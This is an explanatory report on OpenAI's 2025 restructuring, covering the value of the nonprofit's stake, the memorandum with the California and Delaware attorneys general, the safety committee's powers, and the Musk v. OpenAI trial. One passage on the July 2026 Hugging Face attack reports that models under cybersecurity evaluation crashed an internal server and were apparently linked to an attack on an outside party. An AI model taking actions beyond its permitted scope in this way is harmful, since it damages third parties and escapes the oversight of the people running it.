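| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
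| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in early 2026. At that value, the nonprofit is $222 billion better off with shares than it would have been under the profit caps. At $10 trillion, it would be $6.4 trillion worse off, and that money would belong to the other shareholders. Above the break-even point, the nonprofit gets 26 cents of each extra dollar of value instead of the full dollar it would have received under the caps.

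The result depends heavily on C. If C was $500 billion, the break-even point falls to $676 billion, so the caps would already be the better deal at a valuation of $852 billion. If C was $2 trillion, the break-even point would be $2.7 trillion.

The model treats all the capped partners as one group, but each had a separate cap. The nonprofit could therefore have started collecting from the earliest investors long before the last ones reached their limits. It also reportedly owned about 2% of the old business in 2023. For both reasons, the zeros in the table are somewhat too low.

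When OpenAI issues new stock, the Foundation's percentage of the company falls unless the Foundation receives some of that stock too. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain valued the stake at close to $200 billion, which would be about 23% of an $852 billion company. But new investors would also have cost the nonprofit money under the old structure, since each would have added to C.

If OpenAI were worth $10 trillion, the warrant would reduce the Foundation's shortfall relative to the caps but couldn't eliminate it. The warrant pays out only when the share price is above the set price. If that price values the company at $5 trillion, the other shareholders' 74% must be worth at least $3.7 trillion whenever the warrant pays out. That leaves the Foundation at most $6.3 trillion, however many shares the warrant covers, compared with $9 trillion under the caps.

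The shares have an advantage in timing, because the Foundation can sell some of them now, whereas profits above the caps might have taken decades to arrive. At a discount rate of 7% a year, $100 that arrives in 20 years is worth about $26 today. The reported 20% annual increases in the caps would have made waiting even more costly. If all the caps had risen at that rate, C would have grown from $1 trillion to $6.2 trillion in ten years, reducing the nonprofit's claim on a $10 trillion company from $9 trillion to $3.8 trillion, and to nothing after 13 years.

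### Was the exchange fair?

In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the nonprofit received too little in the restructuring. He wrote that it had previously held valuable control rights and most of the profit interests in a company worth well over $500 billion. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, he thought a deal at fair market value would have left it with more than half of the shares. In his view, the nonprofit was selling its share of the trillions OpenAI would make if AGI goes well, and it "shouldn't sell it cheap".

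The simple model shows why someone might value the old claim so highly even though it would have paid nothing at the 2025 valuation. Suppose C is $1 trillion and OpenAI will end up worth either $500 billion or $10 trillion. If the chance of the larger outcome is 10%, the old claim is worth $900 billion on average and the shares are worth $377 billion. The claim is worth more than the shares as long as that chance is above about 2%.

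These averages are not discounted for time, and they are higher than investors would accept. A 10% chance of $10 trillion would by itself be worth $1 trillion, twice investors' valuation of the whole company in October 2025. They must have thought that outcome much less likely, or applied a large discount for time and risk. Anyone who agrees with them should place a lower value on the old claim.

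OpenAI's main argument for the deal is that ordinary shares help it raise money and attract staff, so the nonprofit now has a smaller share of what may be a much bigger company. The fundraising benefit was concrete, since SoftBank, a Japanese investor, had made part of its funding conditional on the restructuring. But the caps would have had to hold OpenAI back a great deal for the nonprofit to come out ahead. If OpenAI becomes worth $10 trillion, the nonprofit's 26% will be worth $2.6 trillion. With C at $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received the same amount under the caps from a company worth $3.6 trillion, almost two thirds less.

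The argument from certainty is more persuasive. A charity that relies on a single enormous payout can't plan, and if the payout never comes, it helps nobody. Even Not For Private Gain accepts that the shares let the Foundation start spending sooner, which is valuable if AI is already doing harm or if the money can prevent it. The Foundation can also sell its shares without losing control of the company, because it appoints the directors through a separate class of stock, as Catherine Bracy noted in a Fortune op-ed (2026).

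On the other hand, a dollar may do more good in some futures than in others. The caps would have paid most if AGI had made OpenAI extraordinarily rich, possibly while many people lost their jobs. The public would then have especially needed the money, and the caps would also have limited how much wealth and influence investors could gain. A 26% stake still pays more as OpenAI grows, but it leaves most of the gains with investors and employees, which is close to what OpenAI said in 2019 it wanted to prevent.

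The two sides also disagree about the process. OpenAI says that the nonprofit's directors took advice from independent financial advisers and approved the terms unanimously, and that the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object. The critics reply that almost all of those directors would also sit on the new company's board, and that its other investors stood to gain from a low price. Bracy warned in an op-ed, as summarised in 中财网's *OpenAI IPO治理风险巨大 投资者警惕非营利控制* (2026), that the conversion lacked an independent valuation and that a court might order OpenAI to transfer more equity to the nonprofit. Both accounts can be true, since a board can take professional advice without commissioning an independent valuation.

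On the public evidence, giving up the profits above the caps for a 26% stake looks like a good deal for the nonprofit if OpenAI remains a large but ordinary technology company, and a bad one if it becomes what its founders predicted. OpenAI forecast in 2019 that nearly all the value it created would be above the caps, and 26% is a small share to accept in return. The best defence of the deal is that the caps were already weaker than the public believed and might have kept loosening until no profits exceeded them. That would help explain why the nonprofit accepted, but it would also mean that the 2019 promise was worth much less than it appeared.

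To settle the matter, outsiders would need to know the old caps and how many shares the warrant covers. They may soon learn the number of shares, because OpenAI is reportedly planning to go public in 2027 or earlier, and a company that sells stock to the public normally has to disclose its outstanding warrants. OpenAI would have less reason to publish the old caps, since they no longer exist.

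## What did the 2025 restructuring oblige OpenAI to do?

The restructuring left the OpenAI Foundation with shares in OpenAI Group PBC, the right to choose its directors, and the right to stop the release of a dangerous model. OpenAI's original plan, announced in December 2024, would have ended the nonprofit's control altogether. Thirteen months before that announcement, the nonprofit's board had tried to use its control and failed.

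### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023, the nonprofit's board had full authority over OpenAI's business and could dismiss the chief executive without consulting investors. On 17 November, four of its six directors dismissed Sam Altman. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave no examples. They also removed OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as chair of the board, and he resigned from the company the same day.

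Altman's dismissal lasted less than five days. Investors pressed for his return, and Microsoft offered to hire him, Brockman and any employees who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it even though he had voted for the dismissal. Many employees had money at stake, because OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Late on 21 November the board agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him gave up their seats.

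No court or shareholder overruled the board. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the episode and concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion, although Altman's conduct had not required his dismissal. But if the directors had refused to reinstate Altman, they might soon have controlled a company with almost no staff.

The consumer group Public Citizen concluded from this, in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, that OpenAI's combined enterprises had clearly been functioning as a for-profit corporation "at least since November 2023". The episode is weaker evidence than that suggests, because the directors were not choosing between humanity and investors. WilmerHale found that they had lost trust in Altman and that product safety concerns had not caused his dismissal. Still, a board that wanted to stop a profitable product would face the same staff and investors, with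 more money at stake.

### From ending control to keeping it

Under the December 2024 plan, a new PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would hire people to do charitable work in health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain pointed out that the nonprofit would have had no more say over the company than any other minority shareholder. OpenAI was under financial pressure to convert. According to The Fletcher School, investors had put in $6.6 billion in late 2024 that would turn into debt if OpenAI did not become a more conventional company.

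Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review of OpenAI in October 2024, when her California counterpart, Rob Bonta, was already investigating. On 5 May 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general.

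Ten days after the reversal, OpenAI wrote to Bonta that many of the legal arguments in a petition against the conversion "collapse under a fair account of the facts". Critics were still not satisfied with the new plan. Not For Private Gain (2025) told the attorneys general that the plan "might be a step in the right direction" but that OpenAI had to give more detail, since Delaware's default rules would not make a PBC's directors put the mission first.

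The two attorneys general spent the summer negotiating those details. Bonta's office signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI on 27 October 2025. Jennings announced the next day that she would not object, and OpenAI completed the restructuring.

### What OpenAI agreed to

California's document is a memorandum, while Delaware's is a Statement of No Objection, which lists conditions that OpenAI accepted. Campaigners and journalists often call both memoranda. The two documents set nearly the same conditions. Not For Private Gain compared them paragraph by paragraph and found a Delaware equivalent for all but two of California's commitments, which concern keeping OpenAI's headquarters in California and the charitable assets it holds there.

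The main commitments fall into six groups. The memorandum does not specify any remedies, so the table lists ones inferred from ordinary company and contract law.

| Commitment | Who has to keep it | How long it lasts | Likely remedy for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Foundation alone appoints the PBC's directors, and it can remove them | The PBC, under its certificate of incorporation | As long as the Foundation holds its special Class N shares | The Foundation sues over its rights as a shareholder |
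| The Foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model | The PBC, under a contract with the Foundation | No end date | The Foundation sues on the contract |
| Directors consider only the mission in safety and security decisions | The PBC's directors, under its certificate | Until the PBC amends the certificate with the Foundation's approval | A lawsuit for breach of the directors' duties |
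| Most PBC directors are independent | The PBC's board, which also decides who counts as independent | No end date | An attorney general challenges the board's decision |
| The attorneys general get at least 21 days' notice of certain changes | The Foundation | No end date | An attorney general asks a court to block or reverse the change |
| Certain changes need the Foundation's written approval | The PBC | As long as the Foundation holds its Class N shares | The Foundation asks a court to set the change aside |

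California has another remedy for all six, because OpenAI agreed that the Superior Court in San Francisco would settle any dispute under the memorandum. A judge there could order OpenAI to do what it promised. The memorandum sets no fine for a breach, whereas each violation of SB 53 can cost OpenAI up to $1 million.

The nonprofit is the only OpenAI entity named as a party to the memorandum, but many of the promises concern what the PBC will do, such as publishing a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. If the PBC failed to publish one, California's most straightforward case would be against the nonprofit, for not making the PBC comply. The state could also argue that the PBC itself is bound, since the memorandum defines "OpenAI" to include the nonprofit's subsidiaries. The nonprofit had so little staff that a lawyer from OpenAI's operating company signed on its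 behalf.

The agreement as a whole has no expiry date, and neither side can end it alone. Bonta agreed not to object on condition that OpenAI had given his office accurate and complete information. If it had not, he could argue that his consent is no longer valid, although a court would be reluctant to undo a restructuring after investors had put in more than $100 billion.

### Who chooses the directors

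The Foundation's sole right to appoint PBC directors comes from its Class N shares, not its ordinary ones. As OpenAI says, the Foundation "can replace directors at any time", but the PBC's certificate also lets other shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, as long as they remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

This is difficult while the Foundation holds a large block of ordinary shares. If it owns a fraction f of the votes and opposes the removal, the fraction of the remaining votes needed is:

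(2/3) / (1 − f)

If the Foundation cast its 26% of the votes against removing a director, about 90% of the remaining votes would have to favor removal. Not For Private Gain estimates that new investors may have reduced the Foundation's stake to 22.3%, which would lower the figure to 86%. Shareholders with enough votes could remove three members of a nine-person board in a year, but the Foundation would choose their replacements. The threat of removal may matter more than the vote itself, since directors might avoid decisions that would unite nearly all the other investors against them.

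The Foundation could also give up control voluntarily, because the memorandum lets its board decide whether to relinquish the Class N shares. California should get at least 21 days' notice, since the Foundation must notify the state before consenting to a change of control. But the attorney general has no veto. To block the move, he would have to persuade a court that the directors were breaching their duty to the mission.

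Changes to the PBC's certificate raise a similar problem. The Foundation must approve any amendment to Article III, which contains both the mission and the rule about safety decisions. It must notify California before agreeing to change the mission, but the memorandum does not clearly require notice of a change that weakens only the safety rule. California could argue that removing the rule would itself break the agreement, but it might not learn of the amendment until after it had taken effect.

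OpenAI's promise about the nonprofit's own mission is even looser. The current mission "will remain its mission as of the Recapitalization". This wording covers one day in October 2025 and does not expressly rule out later changes. The law on charitable assets would limit such changes, but the memorandum adds little to those limits.

### What the safety committee can stop

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board, and its chair may not be a director of the PBC. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, has chaired the committee since before the restructuring. He can attend all PBC board meetings as an observer.

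The committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models", even if a model has passed the company's own safety tests. This is the strongest power the nonprofit kept, and there is some evidence that it works in practice. In May 2026, Kolter testified at the *Musk v. Altman* trial that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, and that its requests for more data had delayed a model on other occasions. He said the company had not pushed back. He did not say which models were delayed or for how long, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the committee prevented a serious harm or only extended testing briefly.

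A September 2024 board resolution and a contract between the Foundation and the PBC define what the committee can do. OpenAI has published neither. It promised to give California's attorney general the contract and any material amendments, and to tell him in advance about material changes to the committee's authority, but it did not promise to obtain his consent.

The committee also needs to know what is happening inside the company. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they had any staff of their own. At the same trial, Taylor described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the PBC as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Taylor was right about who does the technical work, but the agreement makes the nonprofit responsible for checking it.

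The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was the first serious test of the committee's powers. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff traced suspicious activity to one of its evaluations, but they advised that stopping it "was not required". A week later the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, days before the attack. The committee's power to halt a release was of no use because the models were still in testing. Its authority also covers model development, so it could probably have required better isolation or monitoring if someone had told it about the problem. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation, but has not said what the committee knew before the attack.

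### Does the mission come first in other decisions?

The mission-first rule applies only to safety and security. Under the memorandum with the California Attorney General, the PBC's board must consider only the mission "in respect of safety and security issues related to the OpenAI enterprise". The clause also mentions the safety committee's decisions and the board's decisions on these issues, but not prices, the countries OpenAI serves or what happens to its profits. In those areas the PBC's directors have only the balancing duty, which lets them give a great deal of weight to shareholders' returns.

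Suppose OpenAI could offer a free assistant in Malawi that works well in Chichewa, the country's most widely spoken language. It would cost $20 million a year and bring in $2 million. The directors could approve it because it serves the mission, or reject it because it loses money. Either decision would probably satisfy the balancing duty if they considered both the mission and the loss in good faith.

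Now suppose OpenAI launches the assistant and finds that it gives dangerous medical advice in Chichewa. This is plausibly a safety issue, so the directors would not be allowed to consider the cost of fixing it. But they could also remove the danger by withdrawing the assistant, which would leave the farmer where she started, because the rule doesn't entitle her to a good product.

The board can pay out profits as dividends or reinvest all of them, and no commitment to the attorneys general sets a minimum payout. If it does pay a dividend, only the Foundation's part has to go to charitable purposes.

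Directors who must disregard shareholders' interests in safety decisions can still consider money. A director could argue that OpenAI should release a risky model because the revenue will pay for safety research, or because a less careful rival would otherwise get ahead. Both arguments are about the mission, at least in form, so to show a breach, an attorney general would need evidence that the director's real concern was the share price.

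The scope of "safety and security" is also uncertain, and OpenAI has not publicly explained what it includes. Lobbying against an AI safety law could affect public safety more than many product decisions, yet Not For Private Gain reads the rule as not explicitly covering it. Access to a model can also be a security question. If OpenAI has a model that finds software flaws, a hospital that cannot afford it may be left exposed to attackers who can. A lawyer could argue that the model's price is therefore a security issue, but that argument would not extend to an ordinary chatbot.

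The mission can also influence prices and access in two less direct ways. The first is through the Foundation's directors, who owe their duties to the mission and the public in everything they do, including appointing and removing the PBC's directors. If the PBC ignored poor countries entirely, the Foundation's board could decide that this was incompatible with benefiting all of humanity and replace the PBC's directors. If the board didn't act, an attorney general could in principle take the Foundation to court, though judges rarely second-guess this kind of decision.

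Second, the PBC must give the Foundation, free of charge, the research, AI models and staff time it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The Foundation could use this to run a programme that gives rural clinics free access to OpenAI's models, but it is not obliged to request anything. It is unclear whether the promise would cover a service for millions of people, because it was written to support the nonprofit's work and the full agreement is not public.

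The old structure gave the nonprofit much more power over any AGI that OpenAI built. Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that AGI technologies were reserved for the nonprofit to govern, and Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology excluded them. The nonprofit could therefore have refused to sell AGI, or provided it on terms that no investor would choose. Since October 2025, Microsoft's rights have extended to AGI, and the nonprofit has only its safety powers and its power to choose directors, so the price of AGI is now a business decision unless it raises a safety issue.

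### Is the control real?

Robert Weissman, Public Citizen's co-president, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" when the deal closed, because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony has since provided a little evidence of this on safety. Weissman's objection is harder to answer on other issues, where there is still no public example of the Foundation making the company do something its investors would have opposed.

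Not For Private Gain considered the restructuring contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but a "substantial improvement" on the December 2024 plan, mainly because of the safety powers. Its biggest worry was that the two boards overlap. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors are also directors of the PBC. If those nine made a decision that favoured investors over the mission, the Foundation's board could overrule it only if some of them changed their minds. The memorandum requires annual training on the directors' separate duties, which is a modest safeguard.

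OpenAI says the overlap is deliberate and meant to "avoid fragmented governance". This reasoning has some merit, because directors who saw the company only a few times a year would struggle to oversee it. Taylor says OpenAI has the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry. But the company did not respond when CalMatters asked what would keep the Foundation independent (*OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, 2025).

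The rule on independent directors does not solve the problem. A PBC director counts as independent if they are not an employee or manager and, in the PBC board's own judgement, have no relationship that could compromise their decisions. As of September 2026, six of the Foundation's ten directors had business ties to OpenAI or its market, according to Not For Private Gain. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July, lead Nubank and BNY, banks that are OpenAI customers. These ties do not prove that anyone has acted badly, but the directors who have them would lose something if OpenAI became slower or more expensive.

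The attorneys general defended the deal on narrower grounds than OpenAI did. According to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta secured concessions that ensured the proper use of charitable assets and put safety first. Jennings mentioned benefits to "underserved communities", but none of the conditions her office listed requires OpenAI to serve them. She also warned that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom".

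OpenAI has kept some of its more easily checked promises. It had a year to find a second director who would serve only on the Foundation's board, and in September 2026 it appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher and former OpenAI employee. *OpenAI Report Card* called this the bare minimum, done at the last minute, although it came about six weeks before the deadline. Christiano has the expertise to question the company's safety decisions, but his appointment did not change the majority. The first annual report on the mission had not appeared by early September.

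California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack suggests that the state has struggled to get information from OpenAI despite the memorandum. OpenAI had agreed to regular meetings with Bonta's office and to "timely information about its operations". In the complaint, Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted messages, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. If that is accurate, OpenAI has hardly kept to the spirit of the agreement. But the state sued under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which also apply to companies that never signed a memorandum and may be better suited to the case. No court has yet decided what the memorandum's promises mean.

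### What a stock market listing would change

On the day the restructuring closed, Altman called a stock market listing "the most likely path" for OpenAI because it would need so much capital, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. In June 2026 the company filed confidential paperwork for an initial public offering with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. It said it had not decided on timing and that "it may be a while" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). In August its finance chief told employees it would be a public company in 2027 or sooner.

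Selling ordinary shares to the public would not end the Foundation's control, because those shares carry no right to appoint directors. The PBC would need the Foundation's written approval to create stock that carried that right. A listing does not itself require notice to California, but if OpenAI rewrote its certificate for the listing in a way that materially reduced the Foundation's rights, it would have to tell the attorney general at least 21 days beforehand. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's powers and the safety committee's contract will survive.

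New shares would dilute the Foundation's ordinary stake and make its directors somewhat easier to remove. If the stake fell to 20%, about 83% of the other votes would be enough to remove them, compared with 90% in October 2025. Large investment funds often vote in similar ways, so a majority that large is more plausible in a listed company than it sounds.

The memorandum's requirement for a majority of independent directors would become more important if OpenAI went public. American stock exchanges normally impose the same requirement, but they exempt companies in which a single holder has more than half of the votes for electing directors. OpenAI would probably be exempt, because the Foundation appoints the whole board.

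If OpenAI offered shares to the public, it would have to publish its prospectus at least 15 days before it began marketing them. Companies normally file their most important contracts with the prospectus. These could include the agreement that gives the safety committee its approval right and the agreement that entitles the Foundation to free services. Outsiders could then see how OpenAI defines a safety decision.

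Investors who buy the shares would also have fair warning that the certificate forbids directors to consider shareholders' returns in safety decisions. So if the committee halted a model and the price fell, investors could not easily sue the directors for ignoring those returns. That is better legal protection than the directors had in 2023. It would not stop employees from leaving, though, and after a listing they would see how much their own shares had lost as soon as the market opened.

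## Who can go to court when a charitable mission is abandoned?

If the OpenAI Foundation abandoned its mission, the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, could take it to court. One of its directors or some of its donors might also be able to sue. Members of the public could not sue, even though the mission is supposed to benefit all of humanity.

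### Why the claim belongs to the attorney general

The grandson can sue over the rotting house because his grandmother meant it for him in particular. Charities rarely have a beneficiary in that position. If a woman leaves $1 million to feed hungry people in Chicago, the trustees decide whom to feed, so no hungry person there can claim a particular meal. Lawyers call beneficiaries like these an indefinite class.

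No member of the public owns the claim, so the state brings it on the public's behalf. The Missouri Supreme Court applied this rule in 2003 in *State Ex Rel. Nixon v. Hutcherson*, quoting an older decision that a member of the public has "no vested interest" in a charity's property. The rule also avoids competing lawsuits. One person might sue OpenAI for charging too much for ChatGPT and another for spending too little on safety, and both could claim to be acting for humanity. In *State of Del. Ex Rel. Gebelein v. Florida First Nat. Bank*, a charitable trust dispute involving Delaware's attorney general, a Florida court quoted a treatise that favours giving the power to sue to "a single authority" instead of the "numerous, changing, and uncertain" people a charity might help.

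The drawback is that the single authority may do nothing. Under the California statutes that the state's Supreme Court quoted in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), the attorney general "shall institute" proceedings when a charity departs from its trust. But courts generally let attorneys general choose their cases, so the farmer in Malawi could write to Bonta but couldn't make him sue.

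### Directors, donors and people with a special interest

*Holt* is the leading California case on whether directors can sue, and its facts resemble what critics say happened at OpenAI. Most of the trustees of an osteopathic college wanted to turn it into a conventional medical school. A minority sued, arguing that this would abandon the college's charitable purpose. The court let them proceed because nothing in the statutes on the attorney general's powers prevented trustees from suing too.

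In 2023 the same court ruled in *Turner v. Victoria* that a director who has sued a charity's leaders can continue the case even if the board then declines to re-elect her. So if a director of the OpenAI Foundation sued, her colleagues might not be able to end the case by voting her out. (OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, so a court might apply Delaware's rules instead.) But she would have to file while still on the board. The three directors who gave up their seats after dismissing Altman in 2023 are probably too late to sue as directors, as is Musk, who left in 2018.

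Donors have traditionally had fewer rights than directors, because someone who gives money away no longer owns it. Montana's law used to be typical. The Montana Code Annotated's *Enforcement of charitable trust* (2011) allowed lawsuits by the attorney general, a co-trustee or a person with a special interest, and expressly barred the trust's founder and the founder's heirs. Connecticut's courts took a similar view in *Russell v. Yale University*, a 1999 case reprinted in CALI's *Supervision/Enforcement of Charitable Trusts*. A donor's heir, a group of alumni donors and some students tried to challenge Yale's plans for its divinity school, arguing that they should be able to sue because the attorney general had chosen not to. The appeals court upheld the dismissal of their case.

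Many states have since relaxed the rule. The Uniform Trust Code, a model law that most states have adopted in some form, lets the person who created a charitable trust enforce it. Donors also have a stronger case if they attached a condition to the gift. In 2005 a California appeals court allowed a foundation to sue over $1 million it had given UCLA for a professorship with specific requirements, because the gift was in effect a contract. A donor to a general fund has no such terms to enforce.

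That leaves people with a "special interest", which courts interpret narrowly. In New York, someone who is "merely a possible beneficiary" cannot sue, according to a ruling summarised by the New York Appellate Digest. The court looks at the charity's founding documents to see whom it was meant to help. Farrell Fritz's *Representation of Charities by the Attorney General* explains that this group must be "sharply defined and limited in number". The standard example is *Alco Gravure v. Knapp Foundation* (1985), in which New York's highest court let a company's employees sue over a foundation that existed to help them.

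The plaintiffs in the Missouri case had a much better claim than the farmer would have. They complained that a trustee had never run a farm as the stock ranch the trust required, and had never helped children from Carroll and Ray counties pay for higher education. The court still held that they had no standing, according to Ott Law's summary. If the children of two rural counties are too indefinite a group to have standing, then all of humanity is too.

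The farmer therefore fits none of the exceptions. She isn't a director, she gave OpenAI nothing, and she shares her interest in its mission with everyone else. Paying for ChatGPT wouldn't help, because it would make her a customer of the business, not a donor to the charity. If the Foundation promised a grant to her village's clinic, the clinic might be able to sue, but only over the grant.

People not yet born are even less able to go to court. Judges sometimes appoint a guardian to represent the unborn grandchildren in a family trust, because the trust identifies who they will be. A charity for all of humanity doesn't identify its future beneficiaries, so it is up to the attorney general to protect their interests too.

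In California, the attorney general can also authorise a private person, known as a relator, to sue in the state's name, usually at that person's own expense. This could help a well-funded campaign group more than a farmer. The attorney general can refuse permission, and if he grants it, he keeps control of the case.

### What an attorney general can win

A court that finds a breach of charitable trust can order the people responsible to repay the charity. It can also cancel a transaction, remove directors or transfer the assets to another charity with a similar purpose. These remedies could change who runs OpenAI, which a lawsuit over the wording of its Charter could not. They restore the charity but do not compensate the public. If California Attorney General Rob Bonta recovered $10 billion for the OpenAI Foundation, its directors would still decide how to spend the money, and they would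 not have to spend any of it in a country such as Malawi.

The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust* urged California Attorney General Rob Bonta in 2025 to sue OpenAI, stop its restructuring and move its charitable assets to one or more independent nonprofits. Bonta negotiated a memorandum with OpenAI instead. According to the Economic Security Project, a coalition later asked him to revisit that agreement and commission an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before OpenAI lists its shares. The campaigners could not appeal his decision to negotiate, and they can't require him to order the valuation.

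An attorney general's office also has limited resources. One court quoted in Church Law & Tax's *Enforcement of Charitable Trusts* called the supervision of charities "necessarily sporadic" because attorneys general have so many other duties, and gave this as a reason to let more people sue. The complaint that California filed against OpenAI in November 2026 lists eight lawyers besides Attorney General Bonta, while OpenAI can hire as many as it wants.

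Politics also matters because voters elect the attorneys general of both states, and a large employer is important to those voters. In announcing the 2025 agreement, the California Department of Justice highlighted OpenAI's commitment to stay in the state. That commitment benefits Californians but not Malawians, who have no vote for attorney general.

Jurisdiction also limits who can enforce the mission. The attorneys general of California and Delaware have the main powers over OpenAI's nonprofit. If both held back, a more aggressive attorney general in another state would struggle to take over. Officials in Malawi have no role in supervising an American charity, even one meant to benefit their citizens.

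### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk had advantages that almost no other outsider has. He helped found OpenAI, gave it about $38 million and could afford years of litigation. He first sued in a California state court in February 2024, withdrew that case in June and filed a broader one in federal court on 5 August. That November, he amended the complaint to add Microsoft as a defendant. His claims included breach of charitable trust, fraud, breach of contract, racketeering and antitrust violations.

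Musk also named Bonta, the public's official representative, as a defendant. Bonta asked the judge to dismiss him, according to MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025). He cited the Eleventh Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects states from most lawsuits in federal court. Later in 2025, his office declined to join the case on Musk's side because it did not see how that would serve the public interest.

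Musk asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to block OpenAI's restructuring until the trial. To get a preliminary injunction like this, a plaintiff normally has to show that he will probably win and that waiting would cause harm no later ruling could repair. The judge refused on 4 March 2025. On the charitable trust claim, she thought the evidence was evenly balanced on whether Musk's donations had created a binding trust, which wasn't enough for an injunction.

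The order's reasoning was less favourable to OpenAI than its result. The judge accepted that, if there was a trust, turning a publicly supported charity into a for-profit business could cause irreparable harm. She offered an early trial on that question. OpenAI completed its restructuring seven months later, before any jury had heard the case.

OpenAI twice asked the judge to end the lawsuit before trial, arguing that Musk had sued too late. She refused both times because the two sides disagreed about the facts, according to the Daily Journal. In January 2026 she also rejected the argument that Musk had no standing because much of his money had reached OpenAI through intermediaries. That ruling is probably the most useful in the case for other donors, although a single trial judge's decision doesn't bind other courts.

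The trial opened in Oakland in late April 2026 and lasted about three weeks. By then Musk's main claims were that OpenAI, Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves. He also accused Microsoft of helping them.

OpenAI had three main defences. According to Michigan Public (2026), its lawyer Sarah Eddy argued that Musk had given his money without conditions, so he had no charitable trust to enforce. OpenAI also accused Musk of having "unclean hands", because he had tried to hire its employees for a rival AI business. Its third defence was that he had sued after the three-year time limit.

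The two sides started the clock at different events. OpenAI pointed out that Musk's direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had openly set up its for-profit business in 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or that he had not known about it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023, an investment he blamed for the end of the profit caps. (OpenAI did not formally abolish the caps until October 2025.)

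On 18 May, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously agreed with OpenAI that Musk had sued too late. They found that he had known about the conduct he was complaining of before 5 August 2021, three years before he sued (Swift and Miller, 2026, *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial*). The verdict was only advice to the judge, who accepted it the same day and dismissed the claims as untimely (Fortune, 2026). She said there was so much evidence for the jury's finding that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot" (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

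Musk called the result a "calendar technicality", and his lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult, since appeals courts rarely overturn a jury's findings of fact. Even a successful appeal would probably lead only to another trial.

### What the verdict left open

Musk was right that he had lost on timing. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* notes that the case ended before jurors could consider whether OpenAI's co-founders had misused his donations and broken their promises to him. But a time limit is more than a technicality, because it protects people from having to defend old decisions after memories have faded and others have invested billions of dollars based on those decisions.

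| Question | What the court decided |
|---|---|
| Did Musk sue in time? | No |
| Did his donations create a charitable trust? | Nothing |
| If so, did OpenAI break it? | Nothing |
| Did Microsoft help OpenAI break it? | Nothing; the claim failed because it was also too late |
| Did Musk's own conduct count against him? | Nothing |
| Was the 2025 restructuring lawful? | Nothing |

The jury also had no reason to decide whether OpenAI was still pursuing its mission. Musk's claim depended on what he had received in return for his donations. Even if OpenAI had abandoned its mission completely, he could have lost on the merits because his gifts had no conditions. The nonprofit's property would still have been charitable, and the attorneys general could have protected it.

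California also gives its attorney general more time, ten years, to bring a case over charitable property. If that period began in March 2019, when OpenAI announced its for-profit business, Bonta or his successor would have until 2029. For the October 2025 restructuring, the limit would be 2035. The verdict doesn't prevent him from suing, since it concerned only what Musk knew and when. Bonta's conditional agreement not to object to the restructuring is a bigger obstacle.

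Musk had asked for larger remedies than any attorney general has publicly sought from OpenAI. He wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman, undo the restructuring and make OpenAI and Microsoft give up their gains. Michigan Public put the possible total at up to $150 billion, payable to OpenAI's nonprofit, while SiliconANGLE cited $180 billion. Either sum would have come close to doubling the Foundation's wealth. No ordinary member of the public could have brought the suit, even though the public might have gained a lot from it.

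It would also have gained from a suit by Musk, who had his own reasons for suing because he owned a competitor. Critics of wider standing worry that such plaintiffs can use a charity's mission to slow down a rival. But few people without a commercial interest can pay for a three-week trial against OpenAI and Microsoft. If courts turned away everyone with mixed motives, enforcement would depend almost entirely on the attorneys general.

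### California's lawsuit over the July attack

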